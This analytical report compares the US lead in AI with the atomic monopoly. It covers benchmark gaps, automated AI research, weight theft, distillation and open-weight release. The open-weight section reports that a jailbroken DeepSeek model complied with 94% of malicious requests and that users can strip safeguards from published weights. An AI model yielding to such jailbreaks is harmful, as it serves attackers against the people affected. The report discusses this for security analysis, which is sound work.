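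scaling01 also estimated the forward-looking gap to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. Extending Moonshot's and Z.AI's own trends, scaling01 expected either company to reach that level in late December 2026, almost nine months after the announcement. The trend for the best Chinese models as a group pointed to March 2027, or 11 months. So in the summer of 2026 a careful reader could find a gap of little more than one month or of nearly a year.

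In June Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, had extended another trend in *Prediction* (2026). He projected that open-weight models would draw level with closed ones on Artificial Analysis's index on 3 December. He warned against relying on this projection, because the average gap across 18 separate tests had stayed at just under five months.

On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, still 93 days behind the frontier. It used Artificial Analysis's new Progress Index, which tracks models on one continuous scale. Kimi scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The comparison leaves out closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, so the gap between the United States and China could be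 smaller.

Raschka's figures also allow a check of scaling01's forecast, though only a rough one because the forecast was for Epoch AI's index. scaling01 rated Mythos Preview about equal to Claude Fable 5, which Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro now beats on the Progress Index. By that measure, Moonshot reached Mythos Preview's level in about seven months, nearly two months sooner than scaling01 expected.

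Five weeks before Raschka's comparison, different tests had made the same model look weaker. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported on 24 October that the model had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Three days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of the index, which gave GPT-6 Astra 57 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro 46. The best open-weight model had been three points behind the leader on the old version and was 12 behind on the new one. For the first time, tests with private questions or unpublished answers made up most of the index.

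### Why the estimates disagree

Some tests have become too easy to separate the leading models. In CAISI's July assessment, GLM-5.2 solved 96% to 99% of the problems on three mathematics tests, and Mythos Preview solved 95% to 99.5%. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. An index that heavily weights the easy tests will show a small gap. The evaluation group METR also reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that progress is making models harder to test.

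Developers also choose which results to publish. On the tests that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was about two months behind American models. CAISI found a gap of eight months, using a set of tests it had committed to before it saw the results. DeepSeek's figures may be accurate, but a developer has good reason to report the tests on which its model does well. A model can also do better on public tests because its developer trained it for that kind of question, or because the answers were in its training data. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares open-weight and closed models on 17 tests, finds a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

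A model's score also depends on how much computation it uses. On Artificial Analysis's new index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at maximum effort and 35 at low effort, which cost about a tenth as much. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, so the American model could rank above or below it depending on how much is spent running it.

The choice of dates matters more as the gap gets shorter. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind on 23 October, when Moonshot announced it, and 64 days behind on 4 November, when Moonshot released the weights. The gap reached 93 days in December, 29 days later, because no better open-weight model had come out. A backward-looking gap grows by a day every day until the follower's next release, so an estimate made just after a release will usually be lower than one made just before it.

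An American company may also finish a model long before releasing it. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 but released it in April 2025, so a Chinese model's lag behind o3 is four months longer when measured from the announcement.

Kimi K3's apparent success may be partly due to American companies holding back newer models. In July, scaling01 suspected that these companies had finished their next models but were delaying release because the legal situation was unclear. Claude Fable 5.1 came out at the start of September, but that does not show when Anthropic finished it. Chinese companies may also hold models back, and outsiders know even less about those. The published figures therefore measure the gap between released models, which may be longer or shorter than the gap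 between the models the laboratories have built.

Despite these problems, people can measure the AI gap much better than American analysts could measure Soviet progress. CAISI downloaded DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and ran them on servers it controlled, whereas nobody in Washington could examine an unfinished Soviet bomb. However, estimates of the AI gap disagree about as much as the Soviet forecasts did, in proportion to the length of the lead. The forecasts of 1944 and 1945 ranged from less than four years to twenty, and the backward-looking estimates for Kimi K3 alone ranged from 1.2 to 5.3 months.

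### Which gap matters for security

General indexes average over many skills that have little to do with security. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on some security skills. They gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser and asked it to turn them into attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code it chose. The best American models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

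The two institutes also set up a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break through. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this result is weak evidence about well-protected targets. Still, a Chinese model could already carry out an attack of this kind alone, although much less reliably than the American ones.

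These tests also qualify the June reports that Z.AI had matched the latest American models at finding security flaws. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on the Chrome test, against 57% for Mythos Preview. Finding a flaw and building a working attack from it are different tasks, which may explain part of the disagreement.

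For defense, the supply of chips may matter more than having the best model. A leader that wants AI services to search the world's software for flaws, or to watch for attacks at all hours, must run a great many copies. At the end of 2025 China had about 9% of the world's AI computing power. Even with an equally good model, it could run far fewer copies, or would have to give each one less time to work. scaling01 makes the same point about war, where it would matter whether a country had a million of the newest chips or only older, slower ones. Comparing the two countries' best models does not measure this advantage.

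None of these estimates measures how well armed forces use AI. A rival whose models are eight months behind could have more effective military systems if its forces adopted AI two years sooner. Faster adoption could also offset a lag in the economy. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to ciw.news. Robot installations are a poor measure of AI use, but they suggest that Chinese factories automate quickly.

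The leader's purpose determines which of these gaps it should watch. If it wants to repair software before a rival can attack it, the gap in cyber ability determines how long it has. If it wants to offer protection to other countries, computing power limits how many it can protect. If it makes a promise that rests on military superiority, it needs evidence about armed forces, which model tests cannot provide.

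### What a gap of months can be compared with

The atomic monopoly lasted seven times as long as Epoch AI's average gap, but the advantage was not necessarily seven times as large. The first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of the plutonium bomb the Americans tested in 1945, and that four-year-old design could still destroy a city. An AI model can lose much of its value in four years. scaling01 estimates that the length of software tasks models can complete, measured by how long they take a person, doubles about every four months. At that rate, the leader's models could complete tasks more than three times as long with a seven-month lead, and nearly 5,000 times as long with a 49-month lead.

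This does not make a short AI lead equal to a long atomic one. Completing longer software tasks is only one kind of AI progress, and there is no common measure for comparing it with progress in bombs. An older model may also be good enough for a particular attack, just as the older bomb design was good enough to destroy a city.

A lead measured in months is easier to compare with the time people need to negotiate, write rules and build equipment. The United Nations commission voted six and a half months after Baruch's speech and produced no agreement. A seven-month lead that began with the speech would have ended two weeks after the vote. The American chip rule of November 2026 gives existing data centers 90 days to obtain licenses, almost exactly the 93 days by which Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed in December. When AI progresses faster, a lead of the same number of months is a larger technical advantage,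 but diplomats may not be able to work any faster.

A leader that is only seven months ahead can stay ahead for years. American developers have had the best publicly known models since at least the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, almost four years ago, which is nearly as long as the atomic monopoly lasted. Chinese developers have repeatedly matched individual American models during that time, so American developers have had each new ability to themselves for only a few months. They have kept their lead by releasing better models.

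The leader would have to finish a plan within those few months if it depends on an ability nobody else has. A plan that only requires the leader to stay ahead could continue through several generations of models, as long as its earlier stages still worked after the rival had matched the models used to build them.

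## Whether a lead grows: automated AI research and the atomic arsenal

AI models can do some of the work of AI research. If a leader's best model helps to build the next one, the leader will find it easier to stay ahead, and its lead could grow. American physicists improved on the 1945 atomic bomb design, but their existing bombs could not do any of that research.

### The research feedback loop

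The loop starts when a developer trains a model that can write code, run experiments and interpret the results. Many copies of the model work alongside the human researchers, so together they can try more ideas. Some of those ideas become better algorithms, which can produce a more capable model with the same chips. The developer uses them to train the next model, which can do a larger share of the research.

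Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the loop may speed up or fade. Many growth models of the process come down to one number, which Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, estimates as follows:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Algorithmic efficiency is the ability a developer gets from a given amount of computation, and r is the number of times it eventually doubles when research effort doubles. If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the research those chips can do. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1, because the extra research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and slows down if r is below 1. Davidson calls the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion.

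In a simple version of the model, each doubling takes a fixed multiple of the time the last one took:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes six months, the next four take:

| r | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months | 1.5 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

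If r is 2, efficiency would become infinite in under 21 months, so the model must break down before then. It is more useful for showing whether progress would accelerate at first than where it would end.

Past data may overstate r, because companies kept adding chips while they improved their algorithms, and some algorithms help much more in large training runs. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company had tried them with only 10²⁵ operations, the gain might have been 2.5 times. Davidson considers this correction small. With these numbers, it lowers r by about a quarter, which would still matter if r were close to the threshold. An r of 1.2, for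 example, would become 0.9.

### Chips, experiments and people

Researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests need chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labor and computing power for experiments matter equally:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labor × experiment compute)

If AI makes researchers nine times as productive but they have the same number of chips, their algorithms improve only three times as fast. Besides better algorithms, AI progress comes from training on more chips, and factories and power stations limit how quickly a developer can add them.

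A training run takes time, even when the ideas behind it come quickly. The pseudonymous gw (2026) writes in *gw's Shortform* that outsiders usually estimate the largest runs last three to four months.

People still make the main decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Human staff set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. If such decisions take a tenth of a project's time and AI does everything else instantly, the project goes only ten times as fast. A leader may also choose to wait before using a stronger model for research.

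### A breakaway that the usual gap misses

Suppose the leader is seven months ahead, and both sides have been improving at the same steady pace. The leader then automates much of its research and moves three times as fast, while the follower continues as before. If one unit is a month of the follower's progress, their positions are:

| Months since the speedup | Leader's level | Follower's level | Backward-looking gap | Forward-looking gap |
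|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 months | 7 months |
| 4 | 19 | 4 | 7 months | 15 months |
| 7 | 28 | 7 | 7 months | 21 months |
| 10 | 37 | 10 | 9 months | 27 months |
| 13 | 46 | 13 | 11 months | 33 months |

Seven months after speeding up, the leader is ahead by 21 months of progress at the follower's pace. But the follower has only just reached the level the leader had when it sped up, so the backward-looking gap is still seven months and starts to widen only after that. An analyst who watched only the backward-looking gap would miss the breakaway for the first seven months.

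The difference between the two sides' scores would show the change sooner, because that difference grows from the first month. But neither measure will show the change if the leader keeps its best model for its own research.

### How much faster Anthropic is moving

The most direct evidence of a speedup comes from inside Anthropic. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked there for eleven weeks, until late October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current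 acceleration.

Other ways of analyzing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. The tests also consist of well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. Research includes much work that computers can't grade, and even in programming the grades can overstate a model's ability. A March entry in METR's *Notes* found that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests.

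Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR could "confidently" rule out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the acceleration. METR found no bottleneck to Anthropic's progress, but AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August public risk report had understated the acceleration.

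Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers. A leading developer therefore has a good reason to withhold the data that would show whether its lead is growing.

### How much faster the researchers are

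Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic study, estimates that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers about ten times as productive. AI did not speed up the part of progress that comes from adding chips, so algorithms must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, a range Cotra widens to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. By the square-root formula, researchers would then need to be four to nine times as productive. Cotra's estimate is higher because ideas have since become harder to find.

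This result is very sensitive to how much overall progress sped up. If progress had sped up only 1.4 times, the same calculation would imply that researchers became about three times as productive, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about 12-fold. The agreement is less convincing than it looks, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that it was weak evidence about risk.

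Anthropic has also reported that its employees merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argues this implies that individual researchers now work more than twice as fast, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. If coding had taken half of a researcher's time, and each piece of code still needed as much other work as before, even instant coding would only have doubled the amount of code. An eightfold increase suggests extra code can replace some of the other work. It may also mean researchers now write a lot of code for ideas that lead nowhere.

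### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a measure of progress based on pretraining loss rather than ordinary test scores. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how poorly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers use the measure to compare models and set shared safety standards.

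GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct next piece of text was 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the third model.

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on code it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results, leaving out an unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take under five months at the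 new rate and almost three years at the old one.

A loss that falls seven times as fast does not mean that models improve seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved greatly. Most of that improvement came from later training, especially reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. The article also reports that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, worried that the curve's shape might be an artifact of how OpenAI measured it.

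*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December and warned that loss leaves out reinforcement learning.

The acceleration may also have had little to do with AI doing research. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of human research all at once. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. OpenAI could then have trained larger models on chips it already had. gw does not claim to have proved this, but it fits the timing of the break in February.

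If gw is right, the rapid fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog, but if automated AI research is driving the fall, it could continue. A few more models in 2027 should help to distinguish the two explanations.

Broader capability indexes do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) relays METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use a longer output. Epoch AI did find an acceleration in three of four measures, but dated it to the period when reasoning models arrived. The fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed steady progress. An acceleration caused by a new training method differs from a feedback loop because the follower can adopt the method too.

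### Forecasts of an intelligence explosion

In February 2026, a simple model by Kwa, summarized in METR's notes, predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development around 2032. OpenAI aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Cotra wrote in November that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

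Cotra's date is the least certain of these because it extrapolates from about a year of results from one company. The acceleration will compound only if better models bring enough extra research to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas and the scarcity of chips. METR's study supports a large speedup so far, but it does not establish that this condition (r above 1) holds.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative but argue that how fast people and organizations change will limit its effects on society more than progress in the models will. On this view, even if one country's models pulled far ahead, its armies, ministries and companies would take a long time to change how they work. A country with models 21 months ahead might be only slightly ahead in what its institutions could do with them.

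That argument is strongest for the parts of a security regime that depend on institutions, such as training inspectors and changing laws. It is weaker for searching software for flaws, which a few engineers with enough chips can start as soon as they have a model. AI developers can also adopt their own models faster than most organizations. The feedback loop could therefore run quickly inside a company while the government hoping to use the company's lead moved at its usual pace.

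### When the follower automates too

The 21-month lead in the example assumes that the follower never speeds up. After seven months, however, the follower has models as good as those that let the leader triple its pace. If these models also triple the follower's pace, it will cover the 21 months of progress in seven. The follower is then no further behind in time than it was at the start, although the gap in ability is three times as large.

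A follower with fewer chips may get less use out of its models. Suppose the two sides have equally productive researchers, but the follower has a tenth of the chips. By the square-root formula, its algorithms would improve about 32% as fast as the leader's. If AI did all the research, the follower would also have a tenth as many AI researchers, because they run on chips too, and its algorithms would improve only 10% as fast. Automation could therefore make a shortage of chips much more damaging, since talented people could no longer make up for it. The formula leaves out imitation, which has helped Chinese developers stay within months of the leaders despite having far fewer chips.

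METR's numbers allow a rough check on whether a breakaway has already begun. Suppose the American frontier had moved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, as Anthropic's scores did, while Chinese developers kept to the old pace. A seven-month gap would have started to widen in May 2026 and reached about ten months by December. If the frontier had moved 1.4 times as fast, the gap would have reached nine months. Most estimates from the second half of 2026 are shorter than that, so Chinese developers have probably sped up as well. The comparison is loose because it treats one company as the whole frontier and the published gaps come from different tests. It also lags, since a seven-month gap in December cannot reflect anything the leader has done since May.

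### The hydrogen bomb

The atomic lead was not static either, since the American stockpile kept growing. In the spring of 1948, at Enewetak Atoll in the Pacific, the United States tested new bomb designs that used plutonium and uranium more efficiently, so the same plants could supply material for more bombs.

In January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test, President Truman announced that the United States would work on a hydrogen bomb, in which an atomic explosion sets off nuclear fusion. American scientists tested the first full-scale device on 1 November 1952. It exploded with the force of about 10 million tons of TNT, roughly 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, but it was far too bulky to use as a weapon. The Soviet Union exploded a smaller device that used some fusion in August 1953, and a two-stage hydrogen bomb, the more powerful type the Americans had tested, in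 November 1955. The American lead in hydrogen bombs was nine months or about three years, depending on which Soviet test counts as the equivalent.

The hydrogen bomb used an atomic bomb as its trigger, and earlier tests had provided useful data. But the central idea for its two-stage design came from the physicists Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller in 1951, and a larger stockpile of atomic bombs would not have made them think of it sooner.

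### How much is enough

Extra bombs mattered a great deal in the late 1940s, when Stalin could still dismiss the American arsenal as too small to decide a war. They mattered much less once each side could be sure of destroying some of the other's cities even after being attacked. At that point, even ten times as many bombs would not have made a war safe for the United States. China, which tested its first bomb in 1964, kept at most a few hundred bombs for decades while the United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands.

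Some uses of AI also require only a certain level of capability. A rival trying to design a pathogen, for example, has to reach that level only once. The same can apply to defense. Once a developer has removed every exploitable flaw from a program, an attacker with a better model will find nothing to exploit. In practice, developers keep changing their programs and introducing new flaws, so they would have to repeat the work.

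In a direct contest there may be no such point. A model defending a network has to be good enough to stop the intruder it faces, and last year's model may not be. The same is true of planning a battle against an opponent who also uses AI. In such contests the leader gains from each further advance until the follower can match it.

Nuclear weapons may limit how much a growing AI lead helps the leader. A follower that can still retaliate after a nuclear attack does not need equal AI to deter one. It could tolerate a large gap unless the leader's AI became able to find its submarines and mobile missiles or disable the systems that control them. Automated research could bring that ability closer within months, using models the follower has never seen. This could add to the pressure for a first strike that Brundage warns of.

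## How the lead leaks: stolen weights, imitation and open release

A follower can also catch up by taking what the leader has made. Soviet spies had the design of the American plutonium bomb before the Americans first tested it, yet the Soviet Union needed four more years to build one. A trained AI model is much easier to copy than a bomb, so a leak may save the follower more time.

### What the atomic spies passed on

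At least four people at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bombs, spied for the Soviet Union. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist who joined the British bomb project in 1941 and moved to Los Alamos in August 1944.

In *Oscar Seborer*, Carr (2020) compares Fuchs with Seborer, an army technician whom historians identified as a spy only in 2019. Los Alamos told most employees only what their own jobs required, so Seborer probably knew about the circuit that fired the bomb's detonators and little else. Fuchs, a senior theorist, attended meetings across the laboratory and knew something about every major group's work. He had also helped design the American plant that enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion.

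Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. He also described a problem that Soviet physicists could not have found themselves, because they had no plutonium to examine. Plutonium emits stray neutrons that would start the chain reaction too early in the simplest kind of bomb, so the designers had to use a much more difficult method called implosion. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), the historian explains that the first Soviet bomb used the American design because its builders were under pressure to finish quickly.

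Most estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviet bomb project are between six months and two years. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov told an interviewer that it saved one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs's spying alone. Fuchs himself guessed at least one year.

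The plutonium problem makes a year plausible. American scientists discovered it in mid-1944 and tested an implosion bomb about a year later. The first Soviet reactor to produce plutonium for bombs started only in June 1948. Without Fuchs, Soviet scientists might have discovered the problem after that date and had to begin a new design with their plutonium unused.

Distrust reduced the value of the information. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the Soviet project, suspected that some early reports from Britain were a trap. Rudolf Peierls, the physicist who had brought Fuchs into the British project, wrote in The New York Review of Books that Soviet designers checked everything for themselves because they could not be sure Fuchs's description was reliable. Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific head, could not tell his colleagues where his information came from,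 so he presented it as promising lines of research.

### Why a stolen design was not a bomb

Kurchatov wrote that espionage had let his team "bypass many very labor-intensive phases" of the work, in a letter quoted by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). He meant scientific work. The Soviet Union still had to mine uranium and build reactors and factories, which took most of the effort. According to official figures cited by Holloway, more than 600,000 people worked on the Soviet program in 1951. About 200,000 of them mined uranium in Eastern Europe, more than 100,000 looked for it or mined it in the Soviet Union, and more than 200,000 worked in construction. Only about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants that made bomb material.

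Soviet engineers had trouble getting plants to work even when they knew how the plants should work. Fuchs had passed on information about gaseous diffusion, but the Soviet Union produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Engineers also had to shut down their first plutonium reactor to deal with technical problems. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947.

The spies helped even less with the hydrogen bomb. Fuchs left Los Alamos in 1946, five years before Ulam and Teller found the idea behind the American design. According to Peierls, Soviet scientists worked out their own design without useful intelligence. They still had a two-stage hydrogen bomb by 1955, because they now had the plants and experience to develop one themselves.

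### Stolen weights

Stealing a model's weights is more like stealing a finished bomb than a blueprint. RAND (2024), an American research institute, notes that training a leading model takes huge amounts of computing power and data, along with the developer's best methods. OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million on training GPT-4. A thief who has the weights needs only enough chips to run the model and a description of its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. The architecture is a much smaller piece of information, and the thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

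The main physical protection against theft is the size of the weights. The information Fuchs leaked fitted into a few documents, but the weights of a leading model can fill several terabytes, which makes a theft easier to notice or prevent. If a company allowed only one gigabyte a day to leave the computers that hold a two-terabyte model, copying all of it through that connection would take about five and a half years.

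RAND defined five security levels by the attackers a company could probably stop. A company at level 1 can stop amateurs. At level 3 it can stop criminal syndicates or disloyal employees, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. At level 5 it can stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable state hackers, who may be years ahead of publicly known methods.

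According to the same talk, companies do not publicly state which of these levels they meet, so outsiders must rely on general impressions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarizes a July 2025 meeting of about fifty experts. The experts thought security at many AI laboratories was still closer to that of a university or start-up than to that of an organization holding national secrets. They also worried that a company might not notice a break-in for a long time.

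Specialists are still working out what level 5 would require. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from 2026, is a first version of the detailed requirements. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national program to reach that level. Both suggest that leading companies could not yet count on protecting their weights from a great power that made stealing them a priority.

The known leaks needed no such effort. RAND points to one clear leak of a leading model's weights, from Meta, and another more debatable one, from the French company Mistral. Both companies had already given copies to outsiders.

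### Distillation and the dispute over it

In distillation, a follower asks the leader's product many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This requires only access to the product, and it spares the follower much of the work of creating good training data. The follower still has to build a capable model to train, and the copy may be weak at anything the questions did not cover.

In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) accused Chinese laboratories of distilling American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. OpenAI, Google and an industry group have made similar complaints. Anthropic also cited a state-owned Chinese outlet that described distillation as a "back door" on which the country's laboratories depend, and a former ByteDance researcher who called it a shortcut that spares laboratories from building their own data pipelines.

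Two months later, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, estimated the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been twice that, 12 to 18 months, without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). He added that virtually all of China's leading laboratories use distillation, and that Anthropic was closing millions of accounts a week that helped them.

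These numbers come from a company that competes with the laboratories it accuses and wants tighter chip controls. The closed accounts are evidence of a large effort to collect answers, but they do not show how much the answers improved anyone's model. Nobody can observe how Chinese models would have developed without them. Anthropic also credits Chinese laboratories with world-class talent and attributes part of their progress to smuggled and rented chips, so it is hard to attribute a particular number of months to distillation. The delay to Z.AI's flagship model in November is better evidence that distillation matters, because it reportedly came partly from stronger American defenses against it.

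*2028* does not include replies from the accused companies. They could point out that developers routinely use distillation to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. The law is also unsettled enough that Anthropic asks Congress to clarify that what it calls distillation attacks are illegal. Using false accounts to get around a company's terms is harder to defend.

A follower cannot distill a model without access to it. A leader can prevent distillation by keeping the model to itself or sharing it only with a few trusted customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but it then gives up most of the income that would pay for the next model.

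### Open-weight models

Anyone can get an open-weight model without stealing or imitating anything. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The average gap was eight points on its index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April with a score of 151.6. American developers had passed that score by 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. The latest comparable figure is Raschka's 93 days in December, from a different index.

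The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models closed, and the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, so open release mainly spreads the follower's models. The four-month figure is most useful as a measure of the lead over everyone else, including small states and criminal groups that could never train or steal such a model. They still need powerful chips to run an open model, but they can rent them.

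Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. Some models have weak safeguards to begin with. In a CAISI test that Anthropic cites, a DeepSeek model from May 2025 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models.

The lag could grow if developers stop publishing their models. Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese laboratories seemed to be keeping their best models closed, and Alibaba has not released the weights of Qwen4-Max. A follower that wants to earn money from its models has less reason to give them away as they improve.

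### Know-how, publications and people

Training methods can be worth more to a follower than any one model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), explains that a stolen model is useful immediately, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterward. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a follower that obtained two years of new methods could reach the same performance with an eighth of the computation, which is especially valuable to a country short of chips.

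Developers have given away some of their best methods themselves. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. That year, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind also published a way to train AI systems on people's judgments of their behavior, which later made chatbots far more useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a rival that had obtained this method before publication could have improved every language model it trained.

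Selling a product also reveals something about how it works. Once customers could use models that reasoned at length before answering, competitors knew the approach worked and could try to reproduce it. A subtle training trick may leave no trace that an outsider can see.

Employees know other methods and can lawfully take much of that knowledge to another company. The Soviet program also gained knowledge from people who moved, though many of them had little choice. Holloway says it took about 200 people from Germany, including Nikolaus Riehl, who helped set up production of uranium metal for its reactors.

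This makes methods harder to guard than weights. Some methods are so compact that an employee could give them away in an overheard phone call. The twenty experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even weak attackers could exploit careless or disloyal staff. The main remedy is to divide information so that few people know all of it. Protection against the strongest states might also require isolated buildings, intensive background checks and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

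Los Alamos had many of these protections. They probably limited what Seborer could steal, but Fuchs could not have done his job without knowing how the parts of the bomb fitted together. Senior researchers at an AI company also need to know how the parts of their work fit together, and the company slows that work if it keeps them from talking to each other.

### How long a stolen model stays useful

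Suppose a follower is seven months behind and steals the leader's best model. Both sides continue their own research at the same steady pace. If one unit is a month of progress, their positions are:

| Months since the theft | Leader's best model | Follower's own research | Best model the follower has | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 7 | 14 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
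| 10 | 17 | 10 | 10 | 7 |

Stealing the leader's model weights lets the follower catch up at once, but the benefit is gone after seven months. To stay level, the follower would have to steal each new model, so a spy who remains in place is much more useful than a single break-in.

The table is too optimistic about the leader's position if the follower learns from the stolen weights. With the weights on its own computers, the follower can distill the model without the risk of having its accounts closed. It may also discover some of the methods used to build the model. And if the model can do AI research, the follower gets that help months early. With fewer chips than the leader, it could run fewer copies of the model, but they might still be better researchers than the AI it had before.

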